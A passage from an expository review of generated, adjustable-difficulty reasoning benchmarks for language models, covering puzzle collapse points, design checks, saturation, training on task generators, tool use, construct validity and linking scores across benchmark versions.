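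In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested newer models on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's four (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, 2026). Each puzzle has five or six levels of difficulty.

| Puzzle | Results by level |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All six models pass levels 1 and 2; only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 pass level 4 |
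| River Crossing | Most models start to collapse at level 2; Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro last longer |
| Checker Jumping | Several models collapse at level 2 and all by levels 5 to 6; GPT-5 Pro lasts longest |
| Boolean satisfiability (making a set of logical conditions true) | Most models fail from level 3; GPT-5 Pro passes all six levels |
| Water jugs (measuring an exact amount with two jugs) | All models pass level 3, one passes level 4 and none passes level 5 |
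| Graph colouring | Good results up to level 3, then a sharp decline |
| Sudoku | Two models pass level 1; nobody passes anything harder |
| Rubik's Cube | All models pass level 3; DeepSeek V3.2 passes level 6 |

Newer models solved larger versions of Apple's puzzles but still failed once the puzzles were large enough. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these results don't show the limits of current models.

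The order in which models fail also varies from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro was the strongest overall, with about 80% of its answers correct, but it failed a level of Tower of Hanoi that DeepSeek V3.2 passed. Ranking models by their collapse points could therefore give different results for different puzzles.

The comparison between puzzles is much less reliable. The researchers set the levels by judgment, so level 4 of one puzzle may not be as hard as level 4 of another. They also record only one outcome for each model at each level, so a single lucky or unlucky answer can move a collapse point.

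Utsho and colleagues also draw conclusions that their results don't support. They list Rubik's Cube among the tasks where models fail earliest, although it has one of the higher pass rates. The prompt gives the model the turns that scrambled the cube, so the model can solve it by undoing them in reverse order, which may explain the high scores. This method takes careful copying but no search, and a longer scramble only adds more turns to copy.

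### Checks for designers

Changing one parameter at a time is the simplest safeguard. In Apple's River Crossing puzzles, the boat had two seats for up to three pairs and three seats for more, so going from three pairs to four also changed the size of the boat. Four pairs with three seats can cross in 9 trips, while three pairs with two seats need 11, so the puzzle with more pairs has a shorter solution. Choi and colleagues' Korean kinship puzzles, which got harder with fewer steps, also changed several things at once.

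A designer can also hold solution length fixed and vary something else. River Crossing already has two puzzles that take 11 crossings each but produce very different results. In the maze environment, a designer could replace a door with a gate and adjust the corridors so that the shortest solution takes the same number of actions. If scores still fall, the extra difficulty comes from the gate. This direct comparison would be more convincing than a regression over mazes that differ in several ways.

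A program should confirm that a puzzle has a solution before any model sees it. Guruprasad and colleagues did this with an exhaustive search. They then removed each mechanism in turn to see whether the maze became unsolvable, as it should if the agent needs the mechanism. A gate that the agent can walk around adds nothing to the test. They also confirmed that no single decoy could leave the agent permanently stuck.

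The answer must also fit within the model's token limit. Srivastava and colleagues estimate its length in advance and keep the total, including the prompt and an allowance for reasoning, below 85% of that limit. If the total is too high, their program cuts the puzzle's size by a fifth and tries again. For a model with a limit of 32,000 tokens, they stop at eight disks, where the moves alone take about 3,060 tokens. Models with larger limits could get harder tests if puzzles are fitted to each model separately, so a designer who wants to compare models should choose sizes that fit the smallest limit.

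Designers can check for slips by recording where the first mistake occurs as well as whether the answer is right. If a model solves 97% of five-disk puzzles, it gets about 99.9% of moves right, and the formula predicts that it will solve about 77% of eight-disk puzzles. A score near 77% would suggest that the larger puzzle mainly adds chances to slip. A score near zero, with first mistakes around move 45, would mean that something else had changed. The designer could then give the model positions from the middle of the puzzle and ask for only the next move.

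## Do adjustable tasks stay useful longer than fixed ones?

A generator can nearly always make a harder instance by adding a disk, lengthening a list or enlarging a grid. This doesn't guarantee that a test will stay useful, although supporters of adjustable tasks often conclude that it does. A test stays useful only if the leading models get clearly different scores at some setting and those differences reflect the ability the designer wanted to measure. The models may all fail the harder instances, or they may solve them by writing a program that computes the answer.

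### Too hard for everyone

*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025) generates tasks from 25 NP-complete problems. A program can check a solution to one of these problems quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The paper calls the benchmark "uncrushable" because every model it tested scored below 10% at the most extreme settings. But scores near zero distinguish models as poorly as scores near 100%, so the result shows that harder instances exist without showing that they can rank models.

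*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes tasks that people find easy but tedious. Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, couldn't solve any of these tasks once the settings were high enough. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a longer task gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so failure at high settings doesn't necessarily show weak reasoning.

The steps between levels can also be too large. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, GPT-5 solved all five instances at one level and none at the next on each of Tents, Lightup, Keen, Dominosa and Pattern. Comparing GPT-5 with a slightly better model would require levels in between. With only five instances per level, though, the drops may be less steep than they look.

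### The comparison of templated benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how long such tests last. They compared 14 templated benchmarks with 46 others, expecting the templated ones to saturate faster because models can learn repeated patterns. The two groups were similar in age and did not differ significantly on the saturation index (p = 0.10). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large one time in ten.

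This doesn't show whether adjustable tasks stay useful longer, mainly because the annotators counted a benchmark as "templated" if its prompts repeat a fixed wording, such as "What is the capital of ...?" Such a benchmark can have thousands of items and no difficulty parameter. Even if a generator produced the items, the designers may have released them once as a fixed file. The 60 benchmarks also don't include ZebraLogic or Reasoning Gym.

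The sample is also small. About half of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, so with groups of 14 and 46, the saturated shares would have to differ by about 30 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The study treats each benchmark's properties as constant, so it can't show what happens when designers raise the difficulty. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation, but they were also fairly new.

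### A generated test with frozen settings

NOLLI's puzzles all come from generators, but Choi and colleagues froze the settings for each version. GPT-5.5 already scored 84.9% when they published the benchmark in August 2026, so a better model could gain at most 15.1 points.

The benchmark as a whole still separated the top models. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 78.3%, and on 7,500 puzzles its gap to first place is about ten standard errors. But some individual tasks were already close to saturation. On the English cipher, GPT-5.5 scored 95.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 93.0%. On the Korean version of cryptarithmetic, they scored 97.3% and 95.0%. With 300 puzzles per task, both gaps are 1.5 standard errors or less.

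A frozen release of a generated test becomes less useful over time, like any other fixed test. New puzzles at the same settings would prevent memorisation but would be no harder. Choi and colleagues say that any retuning would create a new version of the benchmark. The generator reduces the work of producing that version but doesn't eliminate it.

### What happens when designers raise the difficulty

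In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) used one system to pose problems at two levels of difficulty. The problems include colouring the points of a graph and placing queens on a chessboard. The model must either give a valid solution or correctly say that none exists. The table compares the best and fifth-best of the 12 models they tested, without tools.

| Set | Best score | Fifth-best score | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors |
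|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, 266 problems | 87.6% | 82.7% | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Harder, 329 problems | 66.9% | 42.6% | 24.3 | 6.5 |

The harder set clearly separates models that the easier one did not. Among the ten strongest models, the average fell from 80.5% to 42.0%.

It is less clear that higher settings caused the change. Pati and colleagues also increased the number of problem types from 25 to 39, and they kept a problem in the harder set only if at least one frontier model failed it. That filter could have a large effect. Even the weakest of the ten models solved 72.6% of the easier set, so all ten could have solved the same two-thirds of it. If they did, removing those problems would by itself lower the average to about 42%.

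The harder set also has a high baseline. No solution exists for 30.7% of its problems, so a program that always answered "impossible" would score 30.7%. Three of the 12 models scored lower, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 18.5%.

Pati and colleagues released both sets together, which showed that the difficulty can be raised but not how long the harder set will stay useful. ZebraLogic comes closer to testing this, because other researchers made larger puzzles after its top score had passed 90%. But the fairly small models they tested without tools solved almost none of the new puzzles, so the results don't show which sizes would separate the leading models. Neither case follows a generator through several generations of leading models, which would be needed to show that adjustable tasks stay useful longer.

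### Training on the generator

Developers can end the usefulness of a whole family of tasks as a test by training a model on the task generator. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Problems that the model always solves or always fails are almost useless both for training it and for measuring its ability. Settings that make a generator a good test for a model therefore make it good training material. Public generators such as Reasoning Gym also include the program that checks the answers.

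In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 generators for training. Each starts at level 0, and the program adds a level whenever the model gets at least 90% right at the current top level. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting or multiplication and tested it on 4,000 new problems from levels 0 to 19. Training on only levels 0 and 1 stopped helping once the model had mastered them, and training with rising levels gave better test results.

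This suggests that skill at low levels doesn't carry over fully to higher ones, but the test can't measure how much does because it mixed levels from training with new ones. A developer who has the generator can also train on the higher levels, and Zeng and colleagues set no upper limit.

Small models progressed slowly through the difficulty levels. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 generators at once, the highest level reached after 400 training steps ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the generator and the model. On some tasks, a model never got past the easiest level. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the results don't show how long the same tasks would stay useful to a leading laboratory.

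Training on some generators also raises scores on others. Zeng and colleagues held out 50 generators and trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the rest. For all four models, accuracy on the 50 unseen tasks rose with the number of training generators. Training on more problems from a single generator did not produce the same improvement.

Stojanovski and colleagues found a similar but less even pattern with a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it on several tasks from one category and tested it on a different task from the same category.

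| Category | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% | 11.7 |
| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% | 7.4 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% | 6.3 |
| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% | 2.0 |

Each test had only 50 problems, so one problem was worth 2 points and the smallest gains could easily be chance. A separate experiment trained models on one category and tested them on others. Scores rose in 13 of 16 comparisons. The largest gain was in algebra, from 23.8% to 52.9%, after training on algorithms.

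Adjustable difficulty can make training more effective. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and adding letters as it improved. Even on the longest words, it did better than a model that had trained on all lengths from the start.

Gains on unseen tasks look more like general skill than memorised patterns, so they don't make a test useless. Training on the test's own generator is more of a problem because the model may learn patterns that work only on that generator's tasks. If one developer has trained on a public generator and another hasn't, their models may get clearly different scores for a reason that has little to do with general reasoning ability.

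### Writing a program instead

A model that can run code can also get around the difficulty setting, because one short program can often solve instances of any size, as with the Tower of Hanoi.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested models on hidden formulas with many terms. The model gets the terms found so far and some new examples, and must work out the next term by cancelling out the effect of the earlier terms in each example. This calculation gets longer as the formula grows, even though the model has to find only one new term. Without code, accuracy collapsed as the number of terms increased, and smaller models failed sooner than leading ones. Even small models avoided this collapse when they could write and run code.

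Pati and colleagues gave models the same 329 harder problems with and without Python. The Python version included general-purpose solvers and allowed up to eight rounds of tool use.

| Model | Without tools | With Python | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | +14.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | +21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | +34.9 |
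| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | +1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | +52.0 |

Pati and colleagues report an average gain of 28 points, but only for six leading models. The average across all 12 is about 20. Sonnet probably gained so much because it ran without extended reasoning, so the code did work that other models could do by thinking longer.

Access to Python also changed the ranking. Opus 4.7 rose from fifth to second, while Grok 4.20 fell from second to fifth. Pati and colleagues say that the version with tools also measures how well a model turns a description into a program and manages a limited number of tool calls. Those skills are useful, but measuring them makes this version unsuitable for comparing unaided reasoning.

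The difficulty setting still affected scores when models could use Python, but much less. Opus 4.7 scored about 43 points lower on the harder set than on the easier one without tools, and about 13 points lower with them. With Python, the top five models were within 2.2 points (0.9 standard errors) of each other on the easier set. The harder set still separated them, with first and fifth place 14.3 points (4.2 standard errors) apart.

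Srivastava and colleagues found that tools can nearly erase the score gaps between models. On BeyondBench's hardest group of tasks, four models scored 22%, 41%, 50% and 60% without tools. With a calculator, code and web search, all four scored between 69% and 72%. A fifth model rose only from 34% to 45%. Web search on its own added at most about half a point, as expected if models can't look up the answers to freshly generated problems.

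### Ways to keep a task useful

Designers can keep the generator private so that developers can't train on it directly, or they can publish only its easier levels. Holding back the harder levels works only if outsiders can't generate those levels themselves, and many designers publish their code. Choi and colleagues, for instance, released NOLLI's generators under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Secrecy also can't stop models from catching up with each other. *LiveBench* replaces its questions every six months and delays publishing the newest ones, yet its top models were statistically tied in Akhtar and colleagues' data.

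New combinations of rules offer another defence, because a model that has practised each rule separately must still work out how they interact. Designers can also add new kinds of problem. Pati and colleagues currently use 39 types and can draw on a library of more than 400 problem models. But when Zeng and colleagues tried having leading AI models write generators, they found it hard to get clear instructions, reliable problems and dependable answer checkers without human help. They wrote all 400 of their generators by hand. Adjustable tests therefore share a main drawback of fixed tests, the human work needed to create them, although each new generator produces many more questions than an author could write.

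Code would give less of an advantage on tasks that no short program can solve, but a problem's formal complexity is a poor way to identify such tasks. Large NP-complete problems can be extremely hard for a computer, but ordinary solvers handle many instances small enough to fit in a prompt. Srivastava and colleagues found that running code was the most useful tool for GPT-5 on every NP-complete task in their hardest group.

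Hiding information helps more, because a program can't calculate from facts that the model hasn't discovered. Even then, the best way to investigate may be simple. In the blicket task with a fixed rule, a short program could carry out the method described earlier. NOLLI's kinship puzzles are harder to reduce to code because the prompt doesn't define the Korean family titles. GPT-5.5 solved only 45.7% of them, despite leading the benchmark overall. But these puzzles test knowledge of Korean as well as reasoning.

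Testers can also forbid models from using code. Zeng and colleagues do this in training and compare it to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand when a calculator would be faster. A ban makes sense for measuring unaided reasoning, but the score may greatly underestimate what the model can do with ordinary software.

Testers should report whichever rule they choose, along with any limit on tool use. When Pati and colleagues rescored their recorded runs with a limit of four rounds instead of eight, one model's score fell by 37 points. This drop probably overstates the effect of the lower limit, because a model told it had only four rounds might have submitted its answer sooner.

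## Do scores on generated tasks predict performance on other work?

Critics of generated puzzles say that a designer can keep them hard forever without measuring anything useful. Some designers do start with tasks that models fail, as in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, and scores on such tasks may not predict performance on other work.

Defenders of generated tasks reply that a puzzle can isolate a single skill. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) points out that realistic reasoning benchmarks mix several skills, such as linking facts and doing arithmetic, so a failure doesn't show which skill was missing.

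Psychologists have standard ways to test such claims, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies to language models. Scores should correlate with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and not with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that benchmarks need both before anyone can rely on them to predict performance on new tasks. Many benchmark makers never check. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, only 53.4% came with any evidence of this kind, according to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

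### Almost every test correlates with every other

A high correlation between a puzzle and a realistic test is weak evidence on its own, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on all of them. Zhu compared 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Haznitrama and colleagues also found one general factor behind the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

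If two tests each correlate at 0.9 with general capability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A partial correlation removes this shared part. For tests x and y and a general capability score g, it is

r(x,y given g) = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

If the two tests in the example correlated at 0.87 instead of 0.81, their partial correlation would be (0.87 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.32.

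*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) says that a reasoning score should be uncorrelated with a distinct ability such as social intelligence. Hardly any benchmark for language models could meet that requirement. A more achievable requirement is that puzzle scores should correlate more strongly with realistic tests of the same ability than with realistic tests of other abilities.

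### Toy games and real images

*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison so far. It tested 25 models that can read images on 1,000 questions from game generators and 400 questions about real photos, videos and maps. Both sets cover fine-grained perception, spatial reasoning, constraint reasoning and planning. The models' overall scores and their rankings both correlate at 0.935 between the two sets.

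The models range from small ones with 2 billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences in general capability could produce most of this correlation. Liu and colleagues did not control for general capability, but their published scores can be used to check whether each kind of game measures a distinct ability. The table shows how strongly each game score correlates with each real-image score across the 25 models.

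| Real-image score | Perception games | Spatial games | Constraint games | Planning games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | **0.79** | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Spatial | 0.84 | **0.85** | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Constraint | 0.86 | 0.87 | **0.91** | 0.87 |
| Planning | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 | **0.91** |

If the games isolated separate abilities, the bold figures would be clearly the highest in their rows. Constraint and planning games are the best predictors of their real counterparts, but only by a small margin. Planning games also predict real perception and real spatial reasoning better than the matching games do. With 25 models, differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. The games seem to measure general visual ability well but do a poor job of distinguishing its components.

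Agreement is also weaker among the best models. The rank correlation for the six models with the highest game scores is only 0.54. This estimate is very imprecise, and correlations usually shrink when the models are more alike, but the weak agreement still matters because choosing between leading models is one of the main uses of a benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by 14.9 points on the games, about seven standard errors, but trails it by 1.8 points on real images, about half a standard error. Claude Opus 4.8 beats the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B by 4.7 points on the games but trails it by 7.8 on real images. Both gaps between Claude and Qwen are slightly over two standard errors, so this reversal is probably real.

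The correlation also varied with the format of the questions. For the 22 open models, it was 0.94 on multiple-choice questions about real images and 0.86 on the rest.

*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) had models write questions from documents, then compared models' scores on them with scores on human-written questions. When Llama 4 Maverick wrote the questions, the two sets ranked models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Some other models occasionally wrote poor benchmarks. Questions written this way are closer to ordinary test questions than generated puzzles are, but they have no setting that reliably makes them harder.

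### What counting capacity predicts

Dai and Fan checked whether counting capacity, the longest row of identical items a model can usually count, is related to scores on 66 public benchmarks. They controlled for general capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks.

| Measure | Rank correlation with counting capacity | After controlling for general capability |
|---|---|---|
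| METR time horizon | 0.83 (24 models) | 0.74 (24 models) |
| Balrog, a set of games | 0.87 (16 models) | 0.07 (13 models) |
| WeirdML, unusual machine-learning problems | 0.80 (49 models) | 0.30 (43 models) |

Balrog has the highest raw correlation with counting capacity, but almost none of it remains after the control. The raw correlations with knowledge and coding tests are lower, at 0.24 for Humanity's Last Exam, 0.31 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.60 for GPQA Diamond. Dai and Fan attribute the GPQA figure to general capability.

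The evidence is stronger for a correlation with METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. The correlation has a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.87 and remains significant after correcting for the 66 benchmarks screened. With the six Anthropic models excluded, the correlation is still 0.65.

It is less certain whether counting capacity helps predict a new model's time horizon. Dai and Fan left out one developer's models at a time, fitted a formula to the rest, and used it to predict the horizons of the models left out. Predictions from the general index alone explained 81% of the variation in horizons (R² = 0.81), and adding counting capacity raised this to 90%. But when they repeated the analysis on random resamples of the 24 models, the typical gain was 6 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 30.

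Some individual models also don't fit the pattern. Claude Opus 4 can count to 627 and has a time horizon of 100 minutes, while GPT-5.2 can count to only 152 and has a horizon of 352 minutes. Over four releases of Claude Opus, the horizon grew from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600, so something other than counting must have produced the growth.

Dai and Fan also compared counting with two other generated tasks. One consisted of six grid exercises, from counting a chosen digit among others to recolouring cells by a stated rule. On average, a model with twice the counting capacity could handle grids about twice as large (a slope of 1.00 on logarithmic scales, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.51), though individual results varied widely. The models ranked almost the same on all six exercises, but results on the exercises agreed only moderately with counting, which suggests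 that the exercises measure a related but different ability.

The other task was to track four objects through a series of swaps. With reasoning off, tracking and counting capacity correlated at 0.66 across 22 models. In the 18 models with an index score, the correlation was 0.65 after controlling for general capability. Most of this correlation came from differences between developers. Without the five Anthropic models, it fell to 0.31. OpenAI's models could follow only four to seven swaps, whether they could count to 25 or to 210. With reasoning on, the correlation was 0.31 across 24 configurations, with an interval that includes zero. Tracking also correlated less strongly than counting with METR's horizon, at 0.44 across 14 models.

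Dai and Fan suspect that counting and long tasks both depend on keeping a running summary that isn't written in the text. They say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. They also raise a good objection to their own idea, which is that AI agents usually keep notes, so it isn't clear why an unwritten count should limit them.

### Do generated tasks expose inflated scores?

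Srivastava and colleagues use generated tasks to argue that scores on fixed tests overstate reasoning ability. They report that models scoring above 90% on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reach only about 50% on generated tasks they call "equivalent". If the tasks were equally hard, the gap would be strong evidence of memorisation.

The tasks appear to differ in difficulty. The chart accompanying the claim compares fixed tests with BeyondBench's Hard Suite, which includes Sudoku, graph colouring and the Tower of Hanoi, while GSM8K problems take a few steps of arithmetic. Scores on BeyondBench's other suites show how much the gap depends on the choice of suite.

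| Model | Easy Suite | Medium Suite | Hard Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 54.3% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5% | 46.2% | 33.4% |

All three suites use fresh problems, so memorised answers can't explain why GPT-4o scores 59 points higher on Easy than on Hard. The Easy Suite, which covers arithmetic, counting and simple statistics, is closer to GSM8K in difficulty, and the strongest models score around 90% on it. The two are still only loosely comparable, because GSM8K problems are written as short stories and the Easy Suite's lists can contain dozens of numbers.

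A fair test would change only the questions, and Apple's GSM-Symbolic came much closer to doing that. The score drops it found were better evidence that models had learned particular questions, although new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

BeyondBench has better evidence that puzzles and maths tests measure different things. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with extra maths training scored 9 points higher than the ordinary version on the Medium Suite, which consists of number sequences, but 21 points lower on the Hard Suite. Formatting may explain part of the loss, since the maths version followed the required answer format 78% of the time and the ordinary one almost always did. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that maths training harms this kind of reasoning across model sizes, but their table shows the opposite for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, whose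 overall score rose from 19.6% to 27.6%.

### When developers train on the puzzles

Training experiments give indirect evidence that puzzles and other work share some skills. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained a model on generated logic problems and then tested it on ordinary benchmarks, where it had averaged 49.4% before this training. Training on problems with only "if–then" rules raised the average by 0.5 points. Training on problems of the same depth that also used richer logic, including statements about "all" or "some" objects, raised it by 8.1 points. The gain therefore depended heavily on the kind of rule, not only on the number of steps.

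This shows that practice on puzzles can improve other work, but not that puzzle scores rank models correctly. After models train on generated tasks, their scores on those tasks may no longer predict their performance on other work. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025) trained models on generated graph problems and found a correlation of −0.34 between their scores on those problems and on realistic tasks. In Srivastava and colleagues' own experiment, training five models on 66,000 BeyondBench problems raised their scores on new Easy and Medium problems by 27 to 38 points, so those scores are no longer comparable with an untrained model's.

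### What good evidence would look like

A convincing study would predict performance on realistic work for models not used to fit the prediction, and do so more accurately than a general capability score alone. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran such a study on tests of common sense with fixed questions. They tested 23 open models from six families on four well-known tests, repaired versions of those tests, three control tests of other knowledge, and eight further tasks that should require common sense. They fitted their predictions on five families and tested them on the sixth.

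No correlation between a commonsense test and a further task was statistically significant after controlling for model size, model family and the control tests. Predictions for unseen model families improved clearly and consistently on only two of the eight tasks. One task is to say what a character with a false belief will do, and the other is to judge whether a series of physical events is possible.

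| Task | R², size and control tests only | R², with commonsense scores added |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Physical events | 0.04 | 0.45 |

A negative R² means the prediction was less accurate than predicting the average score for every model, so part of the large gain on false beliefs comes from a very poor baseline. The commonsense tests also predicted tasks from their own area no better than tasks from other areas, and the repaired versions predicted no better than the originals. A fixed set of human-written questions therefore doesn't guarantee useful predictions either.

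Zhu found that a simple baseline, the average of a model's scores on other benchmarks, explained 77% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks of professional and agent-style work. Splitting those scores into three underlying factors raised this only to 81%, and the advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. A new puzzle can improve on this baseline only by explaining some of the remaining variation, part of which is noise.

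A study of this kind also needs many models. With 24, it would reliably detect a partial correlation only if the true value were about 0.55 or higher. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 models, and more if many were closely related. Researchers should also choose the puzzle, its settings and the realistic task before seeing the results, since searching dozens of benchmarks will usually turn up some high correlations by chance.

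Later Claude Opus models could provide a stronger test of whether counting capacity helps predict time horizons, without a large new study. Their counting capacity fell sharply, and they were not on METR's leaderboard when Dai and Fan made their comparison. A formula that includes counting would predict shorter time horizons for these models than their general capability suggests. If METR's measurements matched the prediction from the general index instead, the case for including counting would be much weaker.

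## Comparing scores over time, and what testing costs

Raising a task's difficulty keeps it informative, but it also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. If one model scored 80% on last year's puzzles and its successor scores 70% on this year's harder ones, readers can't tell from the scores alone which model is better. Keeping the test set fixed avoids this problem and also makes comparisons between models more precise, because every model answers the same items.

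### The value of shared items

Suppose models A and B score 80% and 84% on 500 items, with standard errors of 1.8 and 1.6 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the gap between two scores as

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Each variance is a squared standard error. The covariance is the item-by-item correlation between the two models' results, multiplied by both standard errors. If A and B answer different items, the covariance is zero and the 4-point gap is 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If they answer the same items and their results correlate at 0.6, the gap is 2.6 standard errors. Each model would have to answer about 1,240 items to get the same precision with different items.

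Sharing items helps because models tend to get the same ones wrong, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a typical noise level that implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two models' scores. With that correlation, the gap in the example would be 2.3 standard errors.

Testers can reduce the noise further by having each model answer every item several times and averaging the results, though this means generating several times as many answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models scoring around 50% must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if they answer separate items. The required gap falls to 8 points if they answer the same items, and to between 2 and 4 if each model's repeated answers are also averaged.

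Pairing doesn't always change which differences are significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Pairing cut the standard error of a typical gap from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without it. Only three of those five differences remained significant after a correction for making 15 comparisons at once. Leaderboards need such a correction because every extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. In a simulation of four equally good models, at least one of the six pairs appeared to differ significantly 19% of the time.

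Testers can keep the advantage of shared items when using a generator by fixing the seeds for each version, so that every model gets the same instances. If they drew new puzzles for each model, the difference in the example would go back to 1.6 standard errors. A shared seed guarantees less in interactive tasks. In the blicket experiments, seeds controlled the environment but not the model's random choices, so two agents could start with the same puzzle and gather different evidence.

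### Linking one version to the next

Even fixed test sets change when their owners correct them. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it had corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed another 12. Scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable, although the benchmark has kept its name.

When psychologists revise a test, they carry over some items from the old version. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that equal scores on different items can reflect different abilities, and that shared "anchor" items with fixed difficulties put both versions on one scale. Suppose a new version has 100 anchors of difficulty 0 and 400 new items. A new model gets 73% of the anchors right, so the basic item-response formula puts its ability at about 1. It gets half of the new items right, so their difficulty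 is also about 1. The formula then predicts that an old model with an ability of 0, which hasn't been tested on the new items, would score about 27% on them. With only one model tested on both sets, this prediction has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains* (2026), tested a more elaborate version of this method on about 400 models. They added existing datasets to a collection one at a time, kept 100 anchors from each and never re-ran the earlier models. Their predictions of full scores were off by 2 to 3 points on average. On one collection of six datasets, the predicted ranking correlated with the true one at 0.94, compared with 0.91 for averaging 100 random questions. With 25 questions, the gap was wider, at 0.88 against 0.82.

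The method needs many reference models, roughly 100 on that collection. The experiment was also easier than real use, because Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order, whereas designers usually add harder tests as models improve.

Anchors can fail if a developer has trained on them, because its model will look more able than it is and the new items will look harder than they are. They can also fail by saturating. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that estimates become poor when a model's ability lies outside the range of the models used to set the scale, because too few anchors are near the limit of what the model can do. Its remedy is to generate new items near that limit and link them to the existing scale.

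With a task generator, testers can use whole difficulty levels as anchors. If version 1 has levels 1 to 10 and version 2 has levels 6 to 15, levels 6 to 10 connect them. This works only if some shared level is informative about both old and new models. Under the basic item-response formula, two models more than 4.4 units apart can't both score between 10% and 90% on the same level, so testers then need models of intermediate ability to link them. Capacities are easier to compare because a row of 50 items is the same length every year, but even a new separator between the items can invalidate the comparison.

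Testers can also link scores on the old and new versions by running old models on the new one. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that this approach is rarely feasible with people, who can't all answer every item. It is often infeasible with AI models too. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that some of the others were no longer publicly available and some, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

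Re-running models on a new version of a benchmark doesn't guarantee a simple conversion between old and new scores. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared the old and new time horizons of seven models on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same amount. The slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a model with ten times another's horizon on the old version would have about 16 times its horizon on the new one. Joining the two sets of results into one trend line could therefore make progress look faster or slower than it was. Seven models are too few to describe the conversion well, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 models.

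Estimates can change even when the tasks stay the same. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one error in its statistical model lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. METR says modelling choices matter more as its task collection saturates.

### One scale for many tests

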